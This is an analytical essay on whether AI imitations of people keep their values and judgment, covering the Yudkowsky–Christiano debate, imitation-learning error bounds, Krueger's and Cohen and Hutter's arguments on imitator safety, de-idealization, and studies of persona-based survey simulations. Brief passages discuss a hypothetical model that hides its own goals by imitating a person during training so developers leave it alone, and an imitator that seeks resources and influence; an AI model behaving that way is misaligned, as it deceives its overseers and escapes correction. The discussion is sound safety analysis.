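An exact copy of a person would know what she knows and act as she does, so any true claim about her behavior would also be true of the copy. Yudkowsky and Christiano agree on this in Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), a critique that includes Christiano's replies. Christiano had proposed building a capable AI system from many imitations of a person, each of which would think for perhaps a day. Yudkowsky doubted that the system would be good just because its parts were, and he also asked how quickly an imitation would lose the person's good character as it became less exact.

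### What an exact imitation would provide

Suppose a developer trains an AI system to write a program that solves Rubik's Cubes, rewarding it whenever its program works. She can easily check that the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else. In Yudkowsky's example, the program also manipulates the computer's memory to send out cellphone signals. He calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem, because a developer can reward X but has no simple way to rule out every unwanted extra. An exact imitation of an honest programmer would avoid the problem, since an honest programmer who agrees to write a cube solver wouldn't secretly make it do something else.

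The copy would have the person's faults too. A copy of one of the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied would judge trolley cases differently depending on their order. To be idealized, the copy must also match the person in situations she has never met. If it responds as she would to every possible input, a developer can give it facts, arguments and time, and I(m) will equal I(h) for any idealizing operation I that consists of such inputs. A match limited to situations she has met doesn't imply that the two would agree after a century of reflection, because she has never reflected for that long.

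Yudkowsky thinks that imitating something exactly is harder than outperforming it. It would be easier to build a Go program that beats Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century player, than one that plays so much like him that a scholar could not tell the difference. Likewise, a human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A program that could imitate a person exactly would therefore probably be more capable than the person, and its developers would already need some reason to trust it. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach did not depend on it.

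### Three kinds of inexact imitation

"Nearly exact" can mean several things, and Yudkowsky considers three of them.

An imitation's outputs might be close to the person's by some numerical measure. Most small differences are harmless, such as a misspelled word in a letter, but a prescription for 100 milligrams differs from one for 10 by a single character. Closeness preserves whatever depends on the average output, which may be all a pollster needs. It provides little protection if something selects the differences for their effects. Yudkowsky expects the guarantee against hidden extras to disappear very quickly in that case.

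An imitation might behave exactly like Christiano "but 5 IQ points dumber". Yudkowsky thinks this would preserve a good deal, because a slightly less able Christiano would still not hide a transmitter in a cube solver. Claims about his character would mostly still hold, while claims about his competence would weaken a little. A claim about where his reasoning would end up could fail if he was only just able to follow the argument that led there. But it is hard to know that an imitation differs from the person only in this way. A language model can write better legal prose than the person it imitates and still make an arithmetic mistake that she would never make, so its errors don't generally amount to a small, uniform loss of ability.

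Finally, a human judge might be unable to tell the imitation from the person. Such an imitation shares every property of the person that the judge can detect during the test. Yudkowsky thinks passing the test provides no assurance about anything else, which "covers an enormous amount of lethal territory". A judge who talks to an imitation for an afternoon can find out whether it has the person's sense of humor, but not whether it would still be honest after a simulated year alone.

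Christiano accepted that imperfect imitation would not solve the X-and-only-X problem and proposed to solve it with informed oversight and reliability. In informed oversight, a more capable system examines a weaker one's internal workings as well as its answers, so it can tell when an action serves an undesirable purpose. Reliability involves finding the situations in which a system is especially likely to behave badly, or proving that there are none. Christiano's goal was "to set things up so that being a lot dumber doesn't break alignment". If both methods worked, developers could train imitations that made many mistakes but did not pursue harmful aims.

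Christiano hoped to confine the errors to Yudkowsky's second kind by inspecting and testing the imitation. The imitation's good character would then depend on the inspection, and its resemblance to a good person would be only part of the reason to trust it. Christiano considered both problems hard and said he would largely give up hope for his approach if someone showed him that either was impossible.

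How much inexactness is tolerable also depends on the model's task. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives the example of an image classifier. Altered images that would not fool a human can fool the classifier, but it may still be reliable enough for ordinary photographs, including kinds it did not see in training. Carlsmith thinks an AI that follows instructions and refuses dangerous options can tolerate errors in the same way, provided it doesn't diverge catastrophically from good behavior in the situations it actually encounters. He accepts that an AI with great power and a long-term goal is different, because a small error in the goal could ruin the result once the AI pursued it to the extreme. An endpoint claim that someone plans to use as a powerful AI's final goal therefore requires a far more exact imitation than a claim that a model would refuse to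 help a burglar.

### How errors accumulate

Reflection takes many steps, each building on the results of earlier ones, so a small error can put the model in a situation the person would never have reached. Researchers in imitation learning, the study of programs that learn by copying demonstrations, have worked out how much damage this can do.

Take a task of T steps, and suppose for simplicity that the person always does the same thing in the same situation. At each step, consider the situations that she herself reaches, and ask how often the model would act differently in them. Let e be this rate of disagreement, averaged over the T steps. Each step costs between 0 and 1 units, so a run that goes as badly as possible costs T. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the model's expected extra cost can grow with the square of the length of the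 task:

extra cost ≤ eT².

The model and the person are in the same situation until they first disagree. The probability of at least one disagreement during the task is at most e added up over T steps, or eT. After a disagreement, the model may face unfamiliar situations and get every remaining step wrong, making at most T mistakes. Multiplying the two bounds gives an expected total of at most eT² mistakes.

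Suppose the model agrees with the person 99.9 percent of the time, so e = 0.001, and the task has T = 100 steps. The worst-case extra penalty is eT² = 0.001 × 100², or 10 units out of a possible 100. If each mistake added at most one unit and had no further consequences, the extra penalty would be at most eT, or 0.1. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from what happens after a mistake. An average of 10 units could also mean that nine runs in ten are perfect and one fails completely, which matters for a claim that the person would stay honest *throughout*.

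The worst case requires that the model never recover from a mistake. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the bound is tight even for a simple environment with three states. But many real mistakes are recoverable. A driver who drifts toward the edge of the road can steer back, and a person who writes a muddled paragraph can delete it. Good drivers seldom drift, however, so an imitator's training data may contain few examples of how they steer back.

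One remedy is to let the model act and ask the person it imitates what she would have done in the situations it reaches. If mistakes are recoverable, this can reduce the extra loss to an amount proportional to T, the number of steps in the task. A developer can do this with an actual person and a short task, but not with an idealized reasoner, because no one can report what she would think in the model's situation after fifty years of reflection.

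Foster and colleagues showed that the standard way of training can do much better than the older analysis suggested. They studied training that minimizes the logarithmic loss, the quantity that developers of language models minimize in pretraining. Their analysis looks at ρ, the probability that the model and the person disagree anywhere in the whole task. If the total cost of the task can't exceed R, the extra cost is at most Rρ. With n complete demonstrations by a person who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

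extra cost ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where |Π| is the number of candidate models from which training selects. The length of the task does not appear on its own. If R equals T, doubling the length doubles the bound instead of quadrupling it.

This doesn't contradict the worked example. If a developer knows only that e is 0.001, ρ may still be as high as 0.1, and the extra cost may be 10. The new result concerns how many demonstrations are enough to make ρ small. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the imitator did not do relatively worse on longer tasks. The results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

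The proof assumes that one of the candidate models matches the person exactly. It also assumes that the same parameters are used at every step, as they are in a language model, because otherwise the number of candidates could grow with the length of the task. If the person's behavior varies and the loss at each step can be as large as one unit, the bound becomes proportional to T√(log|Π|/n), so the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy can grow with T². Each demonstration must also cover the whole task. There may be thousands of records of people thinking about a problem for an afternoon, but there are none of a person reflecting without interruption for a century.

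Assuming an exact match invites a version of Yudkowsky's complaint that a perfect imitator would have to be able to represent an entire human brain. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when no candidate model matches the true distribution exactly. They compared distributions over whole texts using the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the best candidate is at a distance of ε² from the truth, training on the next token can instead select a model whose distance is of the order of ε²T, up to a ceiling, where T is the length of the text in tokens. With ε² = 0.001 and T = 100, that is roughly 0.1.

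Rohatgi and colleagues proved that error can grow in proportion to T under any training objective that simply adds up the losses at each step. Another statistical method avoids this growth but requires too much computation to be practical. One common cause of a mismatch is that the person has information the model lacks. A model of a woman's letters isn't given the news she received that morning, so the best it can do is average over the news she might have received.

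Errors are harder to control when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites a 2025 result that neither the logarithmic loss nor a count of mismatches is enough to imitate a deterministic expert in such settings. The paper addresses this by rounding the actions to a limited set of values and controlling the rounding error. Language models already choose from a limited set of tokens, so this difficulty affects them less than the mismatch that Rohatgi and colleagues studied.

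### Two models that fit the same answers

All these bounds apply to situations like those in the demonstrations. Once idealization changes the situation, even a model with no errors on the original data can be badly wrong.

Suppose a city plans to charge people for driving into its center and to spend the money on buses. A pollster asks 1,000 residents whether they support the charge. The 600 who drive wrongly believe the money will go elsewhere, and they all oppose the charge. The 400 who don't drive know it will pay for buses, and they all support it. Model A predicts that residents support the charge if and only if they believe it will pay for buses. Model B predicts that they support it if and only if they don't drive. Both models give probability 1 to every answer, so both have a logarithmic loss of zero.

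Now suppose everyone learns where the money will go. Model A predicts 100 percent support and model B predicts 40 percent. Answers from a few drivers who had learned about the buses would help a great deal in choosing between the models. Another million answers from residents with the same beliefs wouldn't help, because among these residents the belief and the driving always occur together.

Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence fits more than one theory. In the notation used earlier, both models satisfy m ≈ h perfectly, but at most one satisfies I(m) ≈ I(h). When the data fits both models, the outcome depends on which patterns the training procedure tends to favor, and these may not be the ones that govern how people change their minds.

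Real training data is messier than the pollster's. It includes writing by drivers who learned about the buses, and arguments for why the information should matter. A language model trained on this data may predict the effect of one new fact well. But people who look up a city's budget probably differ from their neighbors in other ways, and there is less evidence the further the idealization goes. The data therefore does the least to settle claims about what fully idealized reasoners would conclude.

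Christiano had suggested detecting bad imitators by training a large and varied collection of predictors, finding questions on which they disagree, and asking a real person. As Yudkowsky understood the scheme, it might take a million predictors, and he estimated that it would require about 14 million samples, each a day of human thought. Christiano guessed that a small, fixed number of samples for each bad predictor would be enough, though he had become pessimistic about large collections for other reasons. The method is easy and sensible for the bus charge, since the pollster only has to inform some drivers and ask them again. But it can't settle a disagreement about what the drivers would think after reading everything ever written about cities.

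### Whether an imitator would do what no human has done

Some of these hidden differences could be dangerous. David Krueger, in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), points out that human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible program that learns to imitate them should learn something like the planning process, but probably not exactly the right one. A person might plan only a certain distance ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the program might learn to plan without that limit. It might then seek resources and influence that the person would never have wanted. Krueger was quite uncertain how serious the problem was, and noted that the approximation might be good enough for such mistakes to be harmless.

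*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an AI trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they had it. A program that did both would be a very poor imitation, easily distinguished from a human. Training pushes an advanced imitator toward behavior that nobody can distinguish from a human's, so Cohen and Hutter think that anyone who predicts a catastrophe must carefully defend every step of how it would happen.

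Krueger's argument, as Cohen and Hutter reconstruct it, depends on the idea that "achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler description of someone's behavior than "achieve it as a human would". Cohen and Hutter reply that the simpler description doesn't fit the data. Even people who try very hard, such as manufacturers who make ever smaller computer chips, don't first take over the world to ensure success. A program could still fit the data by predicting human behavior in most situations and optimal behavior in a few special ones, but this would be a strangely complicated account.

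Krueger thought a version of this reply was very good when he saw it in an online discussion, but he was unsure that it was decisive. He imagined that a neural network learning in bursts might first learn that people plan, and only later learn the limits and shortcuts of human planning. For part of its training, it would then plan without them. That is possible, but a plan inside a program need not affect the world. Cohen and Hutter make this point against a related argument by Yudkowsky. A program that predicts how someone would plan to manufacture computers may identify which emails to send, but nobody has shown that it would send them.

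Cohen and Hutter also discuss a more sinister case, in which two models fit the same data. One simulates the person. The other contains a part with its own goals, which imitates the person during training so that the developers leave it alone, and intends to act differently later. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt that training would produce the second model. First, the hidden part would have to believe that it exists in a lasting world outside the computation, and it doesn't need that belief to predict people's actions. Second, its only useful job during training would be to approve the imitation every time, which is trivial, so training should gradually remove or repurpose it. They admit that the second reason depends on how the network is built and doesn't settle the question.

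Cohen and Hutter's case is persuasive for a program that only imitates people in fairly ordinary situations. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider dangerous because developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible. Developers of modern assistants use reinforcement learning after pretraining, so the argument does not automatically apply to the finished product.

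The argument also depends on the record of human behavior. No human has taken over the world, but that record doesn't include anyone who has reflected for a thousand years or consulted a million copies of herself. If a model in those circumstances behaves unlike any human so far, an observer can't tell from the lack of precedent whether the model has failed to imitate the idealized human or has done what that human would do too.

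One of Cohen and Hutter's other replies supports the safety of imitators but weakens the competence claim, and with it the hope of getting wisdom from a prompt. Some people worry that a model might treat its text as a story about a superintelligent AI and continue it by taking over the real world. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author can describe how such a character conquers a fictional world but doesn't know how to conquer the real one, so a model that imitates the author won't know either. By the same reasoning, a pure imitator that answers as the electrician who has thought about tax policy for a century will produce only what human authors would write for him.

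### Which conclusions survive without the idealization

Scientists have a similar problem whenever they apply a simplified model to the world. Physicists treat a gas as a collection of particles that take up no space, and economists describe consumers who know everything. De-idealization is the attempt to remove such assumptions, or at least to check that the conclusions don't depend on them. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, cite the philosopher John Earman's principle that an effect isn't genuine if it disappears when the idealizations are removed.

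The exact copy is itself an idealization, with e set to zero, and Ross and Bagnell's bound lets us apply Earman's test to it. For a task of fixed length, eT² shrinks to zero as e does, so a conclusion about the exact copy is approximately true of a very good imitation. But if e stays fixed while the task gets longer, the bound soon becomes useless. At e = 0.001, it reaches T, the highest possible loss, after 1,000 steps. To guarantee less than one unit of extra loss over a million steps, e would have to be below one in a trillion. An exact copy given unlimited time therefore has a guarantee that no imperfect copy has, however good it is, although real imitations may do much better than the worst case.

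In *Deidealization*, Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) use examples from economics to argue that scientists can seldom remove an idealization by simply reversing the steps that introduced it. The parts of a model depend on one another, so restoring a missing factor may mean rebuilding the rest of the model rather than changing one number. Factors too small to matter individually may also matter together. Some idealizations are harmless because correcting them would hardly change the prediction. For others, scientists can at least work out from theory how large the error will be. The most serious idealizations are those that nobody knows how to correct.

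Their most relevant example is an economic agent described by Frank Knight in 1921, who has perfect knowledge of the present and perfect foresight. Knight later observed that this agent was just a slot machine, with no intelligence or power of reasoning, since someone who already knows everything has nothing to work out. To make him realistic, an economist would have to give him both some ignorance and the ability to reason under uncertainty, and Knuuttila and Morgan describe adding that ability as a considerable problem in artificial intelligence.

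Intuitions about a fully informed advisor can also mislead us about a model. Lonnie-Plus already knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, but a model advising the real Lonnie has to infer this from the symptoms he describes, decide whether to ask another question, and recognize when he should see a doctor. Lonnie-Plus never has to do these things, so the thought experiment provides no evidence that the model can do them.

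Luo and Chua accept much of this criticism but think it makes de-idealization sound harder than it needs to be. Scientists never have a complete description of reality to compare a model with, but they can still show that the model is close enough to something more realistic in the respects that matter for their purpose. A stick figure, for example, is a good model of a person for studying how arms and legs swing in walking, but useless for studying facial expressions.

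Their simplest method is to place the idealized model in a family of more realistic ones. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose molecules have no size and don't attract one another. The van der Waals equation adds a constant a for the attraction and b for the size:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

As a and b approach zero, the van der Waals equation reduces to the ideal gas law. The ideal law is safe to use at low pressure and high temperature, where the corrections are small.

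A similar series exists for Lonnie, because people can know more or less about dehydration. If travelers who learn a little about it want milk somewhat less, and those who learn more want it less still, the claim about Lonnie-Plus seems to extend a visible trend. There is no such series for Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self, who prefers the mirrors to the puppies. Even a visible trend doesn't always hold at the limit. Luo and Chua mention that when physicists let the cosmological constant shrink to zero, so that curved spacetime approaches flat spacetime, the energy changes discontinuously. A person who knows everything might likewise differ sharply from anyone who knows a great deal.

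Luo and Chua also describe a method that uses measurements. As scientists refine a model, its predictions should come closer to what they observe in a range of circumstances, and they can use the remaining gap to judge where to rely on it. Deliberative polls could provide such measurements for models of informed opinion, at least for changes in opinion about as large as those a weekend of deliberation produces. If successive models predicted these changes increasingly accurately, we would have some reason to trust a forecast for a slightly better-informed public.

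Christiano's later work also favors staying close to the known case. His 2012 proposal relied on an emulated person, but he now defines the AI's goal through the judgments of people who live in the real world under the AI's protection, and who would ideally be indistinguishable from people who will really exist. They mostly say what they want for their own future, and they can pass harder questions to people further along. He explained that an AI would find such people easier to predict, and that hypothetical humans very unlike us might behave strangely and reach conclusions that are bad, or at least different from ours.

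This replaces one large idealization with a chain of small ones, each easier to check. Errors can still accumulate over a long chain. Someone also objected that the chain might pass through improbable futures, which the AI would have had little reason to learn to predict. Christiano himself raised the possibility that a person late in the chain might realize that an early step was a mistake but keep quiet, because correcting it would mean that her own world never came to exist. He said it was not clear how to handle this.

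## Models of what people think now and what they would think if informed

Researchers have tested how well language models reproduce what people think now far more often than how well they reproduce what people would think if informed. The first kind of test needs only one survey of real people, while the second also requires informing them and surveying them again.

### Matching individual answers

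Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used interviews to model 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on social issues. The researchers then put the whole transcript into the prompt of a language model, GPT-4o, and told it to answer as that person. The model and the person both answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behavior.

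People do not always give the same answer twice, so Park and colleagues surveyed the participants again two weeks later. They used the results to define

normalized accuracy = (share of a person's answers that the model matches) / (share that the person repeats two weeks later).

On average, the model matched 68.85 percent of people's answers, and people repeated 81.25 percent of their own, a ratio of about 0.85. The ratio was 0.71 for a model given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology.

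The model scored 0.85, which means it was right 69 percent of the time, when random guessing would have been right 27 percent of the time. Even a model that scored 1, matching a person's answers as often as the person does after two weeks, would not be a copy of that person. People often change their answers because of mood or carelessness, and such changes tend to cancel out across many people. A model's mistakes could instead all be in the same direction.

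In 2026, Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Given each person's interview and answers to other survey questions, the model matched 72.8 percent of the person's answers. When asked again, people repeated 79.5 percent of their own answers, so the normalized accuracy was about 0.92. Given only demographic facts, the model matched 60.4 percent.

Part of this accuracy comes from facts about people's circumstances. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Predicting that answer doesn't require a model of how the student thinks. The richer prompts also didn't improve predictions in games played for real money, such as deciding how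 much of a sum to share with a stranger. None of the prompted models predicted a participant's choices appreciably better than the average participant's choice did.

### Averages and individuals

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) reports weaker results for digital twins, which are models of particular people. The researchers invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes toward hiring by algorithm and willingness to share misinformation. Each twin's prompt contained that person's earlier answers. The paper defines accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. The twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 when given only 14 demographic facts about the person and 0.734 when given no information about them.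 Random answers scored 0.629.

The long record of answers helped more with telling people apart. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which averaged 0.20 for the full twins and 0.145 for the demographic ones. To illustrate the difference between accuracy and correlation, they describe two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A demographic model might predict 3 for both, while a pair of twins might predict 3 and 5. Both sets of predictions are wrong by one point for each person, but only the twins put the two people in the right order. The demographic model would be more useful to a pollster who wants the average, which it gets exactly right, and the twins would be more useful to a campaigner who wants to know which of the two feels less in control.

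Newer models with better information capture more of the individual. Park and colleagues found that when Claude Opus 5.5 was given demographic facts about a person, its answers matched those of a persona with no personal details 75 percent of the time and the person's own answers 61 percent of the time. When it was given the person's interview and survey answers, it matched the persona 64 percent of the time and the person 73 percent.

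*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) is less encouraging. It reports a correlation of 0.77 between people's average answers and a model's average predictions across 133 questions. But only a small association remained when the researchers subtracted each question's average from the answers to test whether the model could predict how a person's answers differ from the average.

Models also tend to portray people as more alike than they are. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues studied. The Pew Research Center has run its own experiments with simulated respondents and reports that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

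Models predict people's answers more accurately on familiar questions. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe tests by Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people. A simulated sample came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. A model's training data may include dozens of polls about a president's approval, but it includes none about what the public would think after learning everything relevant to a tax. Good results on well-known questions are therefore a poor guide to how accurately the model would predict that informed opinion.

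### A model of one philosopher

A philosopher's publications over decades are a much better record of his thinking than a two-hour interview. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, who wrote about consciousness, free will and evolution. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. For each question, participants then saw Dennett's answer alongside four from the model and tried to pick his.

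Experts on Dennett's work identified Dennett's own answer 51 percent of the time. Guessing would have produced 20 percent, and the researchers had predicted 80 percent. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

Yudkowsky had this kind of test in mind when he warned that an imitation shares only the properties its judge can detect. The experts could check whether a few sentences sounded like Dennett and fitted what they remembered of his views. Even so, some of the model's answers misstated those views. A current model would probably fool more experts than GPT-3 did, but they would still be judging single answers to questions that Dennett had often already discussed in print. Dennett died in 2024, so nobody can now find out whether the model would respond to a good new objection as he would have.

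### Personas that know too much

To predict how information would change someone's mind, a model must first represent what the person thinks without it, which is difficult. In Peng and colleagues' studies, when questions had correct answers, the twins tended to answer correctly even when their human counterparts did not. The twins also chose answers that suggested better quantitative judgment. Park and colleagues found that interviews and survey answers reduced seven of the eight distortions they measured by roughly half, but had no measurable effect on the eighth, the tendency to act too rationally in the money games.

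Suppose a researcher builds a persona of Lonnie, the dehydrated traveler who craves milk. If the persona already asks for clear fluids, telling it about dehydration changes nothing, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the information would not affect the real Lonnie.

In this case the persona is a poor model of Lonnie but a fairly good model of Lonnie-Plus, his perfectly informed advisor. Peng and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that models generally differ from people because they know more. Their twins were more likely than people to believe that others are fair, more willing to pay taxes for health care, and less worried that targeted advertising intrudes on their privacy. Perhaps people would move toward some of these views if they knew more. But the differences could equally come from the training text or from the way developers turned the model into an assistant,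 and we can't tell which explanation is right from a twin's answer.

### Estimating informed opinion from a survey

Political scientists were estimating what an informed public would think long before language models existed. Larry Bartels and Scott Althaus developed the best-known method in the 1990s. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), Althaus is concerned that opinion surveys can misrepresent the mix of views in a society because political knowledge is scarce and unevenly distributed. A survey gives the same weight to a well-considered answer and a confused one, and some groups have more opportunity than others to learn about politics.

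Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, explains how the method works. A survey asks people for their opinion on a policy, their personal characteristics, and the answers to a short quiz about politics, with questions such as which party controls Congress. The researcher then fits an equation that predicts each person's opinion. With a single characteristic x and a quiz score k, it might be

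P(support) = σ(a + bk + cx + dkx),

where σ is the logistic function and the researcher chooses a, b, c and d to fit the survey. The last term allows knowledge to have different effects on different groups. Finally, the researcher sets k to its highest value for everyone, leaves x alone, and averages the new predictions. The result is an estimate of what the same population would think if everybody could answer every question in the quiz.

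With only two groups and two levels of knowledge, the calculation needs no equation. Suppose a quarter of each group is informed:

| Group | Share of population | Support among uninformed | Support among informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 45% |

Current support in group A is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 50 = 65 percent. In group B it is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 45 = 41.25 percent. Support in the whole population is therefore 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 41.25 = 55.5 percent. If everyone were informed, estimated support would be 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 45 = 48 percent, and the policy would lose its majority.

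This estimate assumes that the uninformed members of a group would, if informed, agree with its currently informed members, which could easily be false. Perhaps the informed members of group A own small businesses, which gave them a reason to follow politics and a reason to dislike the policy. If the informed members of both groups already held their current views before they learned anything, and the uninformed members would also keep theirs after learning more, then informing everybody would leave support at 55.5 percent. The survey results would be the same whether the uninformed members would change their views or keep them. This is the same kind of underdetermination as in the driving charge example.

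Researchers try to reduce the problem by including more characteristics in the equation, but they have to decide which ones. Ahlstrom-Vij applied the method to a British survey in which 49.4 percent of respondents favored remaining in the European Union in the 2016 referendum. His main equation estimated that 54.5 percent would have favored remaining if fully informed. The estimate rose to 55.7 percent when he left out party identity and union membership, and fell to 51.9 percent when he added a measure of authoritarian attitudes to the main equation. All three estimates were higher than the survey figure, but the largest increase was two and a half times the smallest.

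Ahlstrom-Vij prefers to leave authoritarianism out. He argues that learning about politics early in life can affect whether someone develops an authoritarian disposition, so holding it fixed would hide part of the effect of information. But if the disposition also makes people less inclined to learn about politics, the estimated effect of information will include some of the disposition's effect when it is left out. The survey alone can't determine which of these matters more.

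The changes are usually moderate. According to Ahlstrom-Vij, Althaus found an average difference of 6.5 percentage points between actual and informed opinion for the public as a whole, and 12.8 points for individuals. Bartels estimated that incumbents in American presidential elections do almost five points better, and Democrats almost two points better, than they would with fully informed voters. None of the six elections he studied would have had a different winner.

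In his book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, Althaus connects such estimates to an ideal much like the one in full-information theories. He quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who equates people's interests with the preferences they would have under perfect information, including what they would learn by living out the consequences of each choice. A quiz about officeholders measures much less than this. Ahlstrom-Vij defends the quiz as a sign of wider political knowledge, since people who can name several foreign leaders usually know many other things about politics. He does not claim that his informed voters are free from error. His method therefore supports claims about which way ordinary political knowledge moves opinion, but not about what people would prefer under perfect information.

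Althaus preferred this method to deliberative polls because he thought well-informed people have background knowledge and ways of thinking about politics that nobody acquires in a weekend. The statistical method can study people who took years to become informed. Its weakness is that it compares them with other people, whereas a deliberative poll compares the same people before and after they deliberate. Sturgis (2003) applied both methods to the same sample in *Knowledge and collective preferences*. Both indicated that political awareness strongly affects opinion on a range of prominent issues.

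A language model that answers as "a well-informed electrician" may do something similar to the statistical method without an explicit equation. Its training text includes writing by electricians who know a lot about taxes and by others who know little. If the model gives the persona the opinions of the well-informed electricians, it relies on Althaus's assumption, and nobody can check which characteristics it held fixed.

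### Predicting responses to experiments and arguments

Experiments provide a more direct test because the researchers change what people see. Park and colleagues ran five psychological experiments on both their participants and the simulations, including one on how a person's intentions affect the blame that others assign. Simulations given interviews and survey answers predicted which effects would be large and which small, with a correlation of 0.92 across the five experiments. But they typically exaggerated the effects by a factor of about 4.9, compared with 8.2 for simulations given only demographic facts.

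Five experiments are very few, and reports of some of them may have been in the model's training data. Peng and colleagues found signs of this when they studied the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. Their twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new version. The new version is more relevant to predicting what an idealized person would think, because no researcher has written up that person's situation.

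A model that predicts differences between individuals well can still get the average effect wrong. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports this for proportion dominance, a bias that leads people to value saving lives more when those lives are a larger share of the people at risk. Of the effects tested on one set of twins, the twins predicted individual differences best for this one, yet their average effect went in the wrong direction. For framing, in which a change of wording alters people's choices, the twins closely reproduced the average effect but barely predicted which individuals departed from it.

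Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, varied the arguments instead. They asked models to vote as 710 members of the parliament on 47 proposals, after reading anonymized speeches from the debates. The best model achieved an F1 score, a measure of predictive success with a maximum of 1, of 0.793. Always predicting the most common vote would have scored 0.666. When the researchers replaced the speeches with new ones that took the opposite side, the score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753 in the version they tested.

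So the model could predict votes well while making little use of the arguments. This may be realistic, since members of parliament usually know their party's position before they hear the speeches. But no one knows how the real members would have voted after hearing the reversed debates, so the experiment can't show whether the simulated politicians were more stubborn than the real ones.

### America in One Room

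That requires giving people and models the same information. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used data from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll. Its 526 participants, all registered voters, received briefings on immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy.

Wali and Tayyab wrote a persona for each participant from 13 characteristics, including party, age, race, education, income and state. A model answered each question on a scale from 0 to 10, once without a briefing and once with one, and gave its second answer without seeing its first. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions as all 526 personas. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 of the questions as all the personas, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 answered 20 as a sample of 100 personas.

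The most striking results concern hostility toward the other party, which five questions measured by asking how well certain statements describe "those people", meaning its supporters. Wali and Tayyab calculate that hostility fell slightly among the participants (−0.21) and much more among the personas of Claude (−1.04), Gemini (−1.36) and Llama (−1.42). It hardly changed among DeepSeek's personas (+0.02) and rose among GPT-5.1's (+0.50). The rise in GPT-5.1 appeared among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

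The average changes in agreement with each statement show a problem with these totals:

| Statement about "those people" | Participants | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| They believe untrue things | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| They are not thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| They have good reasons for their views | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
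| They look out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |

Agreeing that opponents have good reasons is friendly, but it counts as hostile in the published averages. If we reverse that item's sign, the participants' change is −0.62, GPT-5.1's is +0.53 and Gemini's is −1.31. GPT-5.1 still moved in the wrong direction, but Gemini overshot by a factor of about two, rather than the 6.5 that Wali and Tayyab report.

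Wali and Tayyab present GPT-5.1 as reproducing people's initial opinions and then changing them in the wrong direction. But on these five questions, its initial opinions were not very accurate either. For the statement that opponents believe untrue things, participants began with an average of 7.67 and GPT-5.1's personas with 4.47. On whether opponents know enough, the personas started more than a point below the participants and finished at 6.03, almost exactly the participants' final 5.96. A researcher who compared only the final surveys would have rated the model highly on that question, even though its answers had changed in a way that people's did not.

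When Wali and Tayyab replaced the policy material with Wikipedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess, hostility toward the other party fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Those articles give no reason to think better of the other party, so the presence of a long text before the question evidently affects the answer. The difference between a model's answers with and without the briefing therefore doesn't measure only the effect of the briefing's content. If we subtract the effect of the irrelevant text, the policy briefing made GPT-5.1 more hostile by 1.25 points and Gemini less hostile by 0.61. This strengthens the evidence that political content caused GPT-5.1's reversal, but it removes more than half of Gemini's apparent change.

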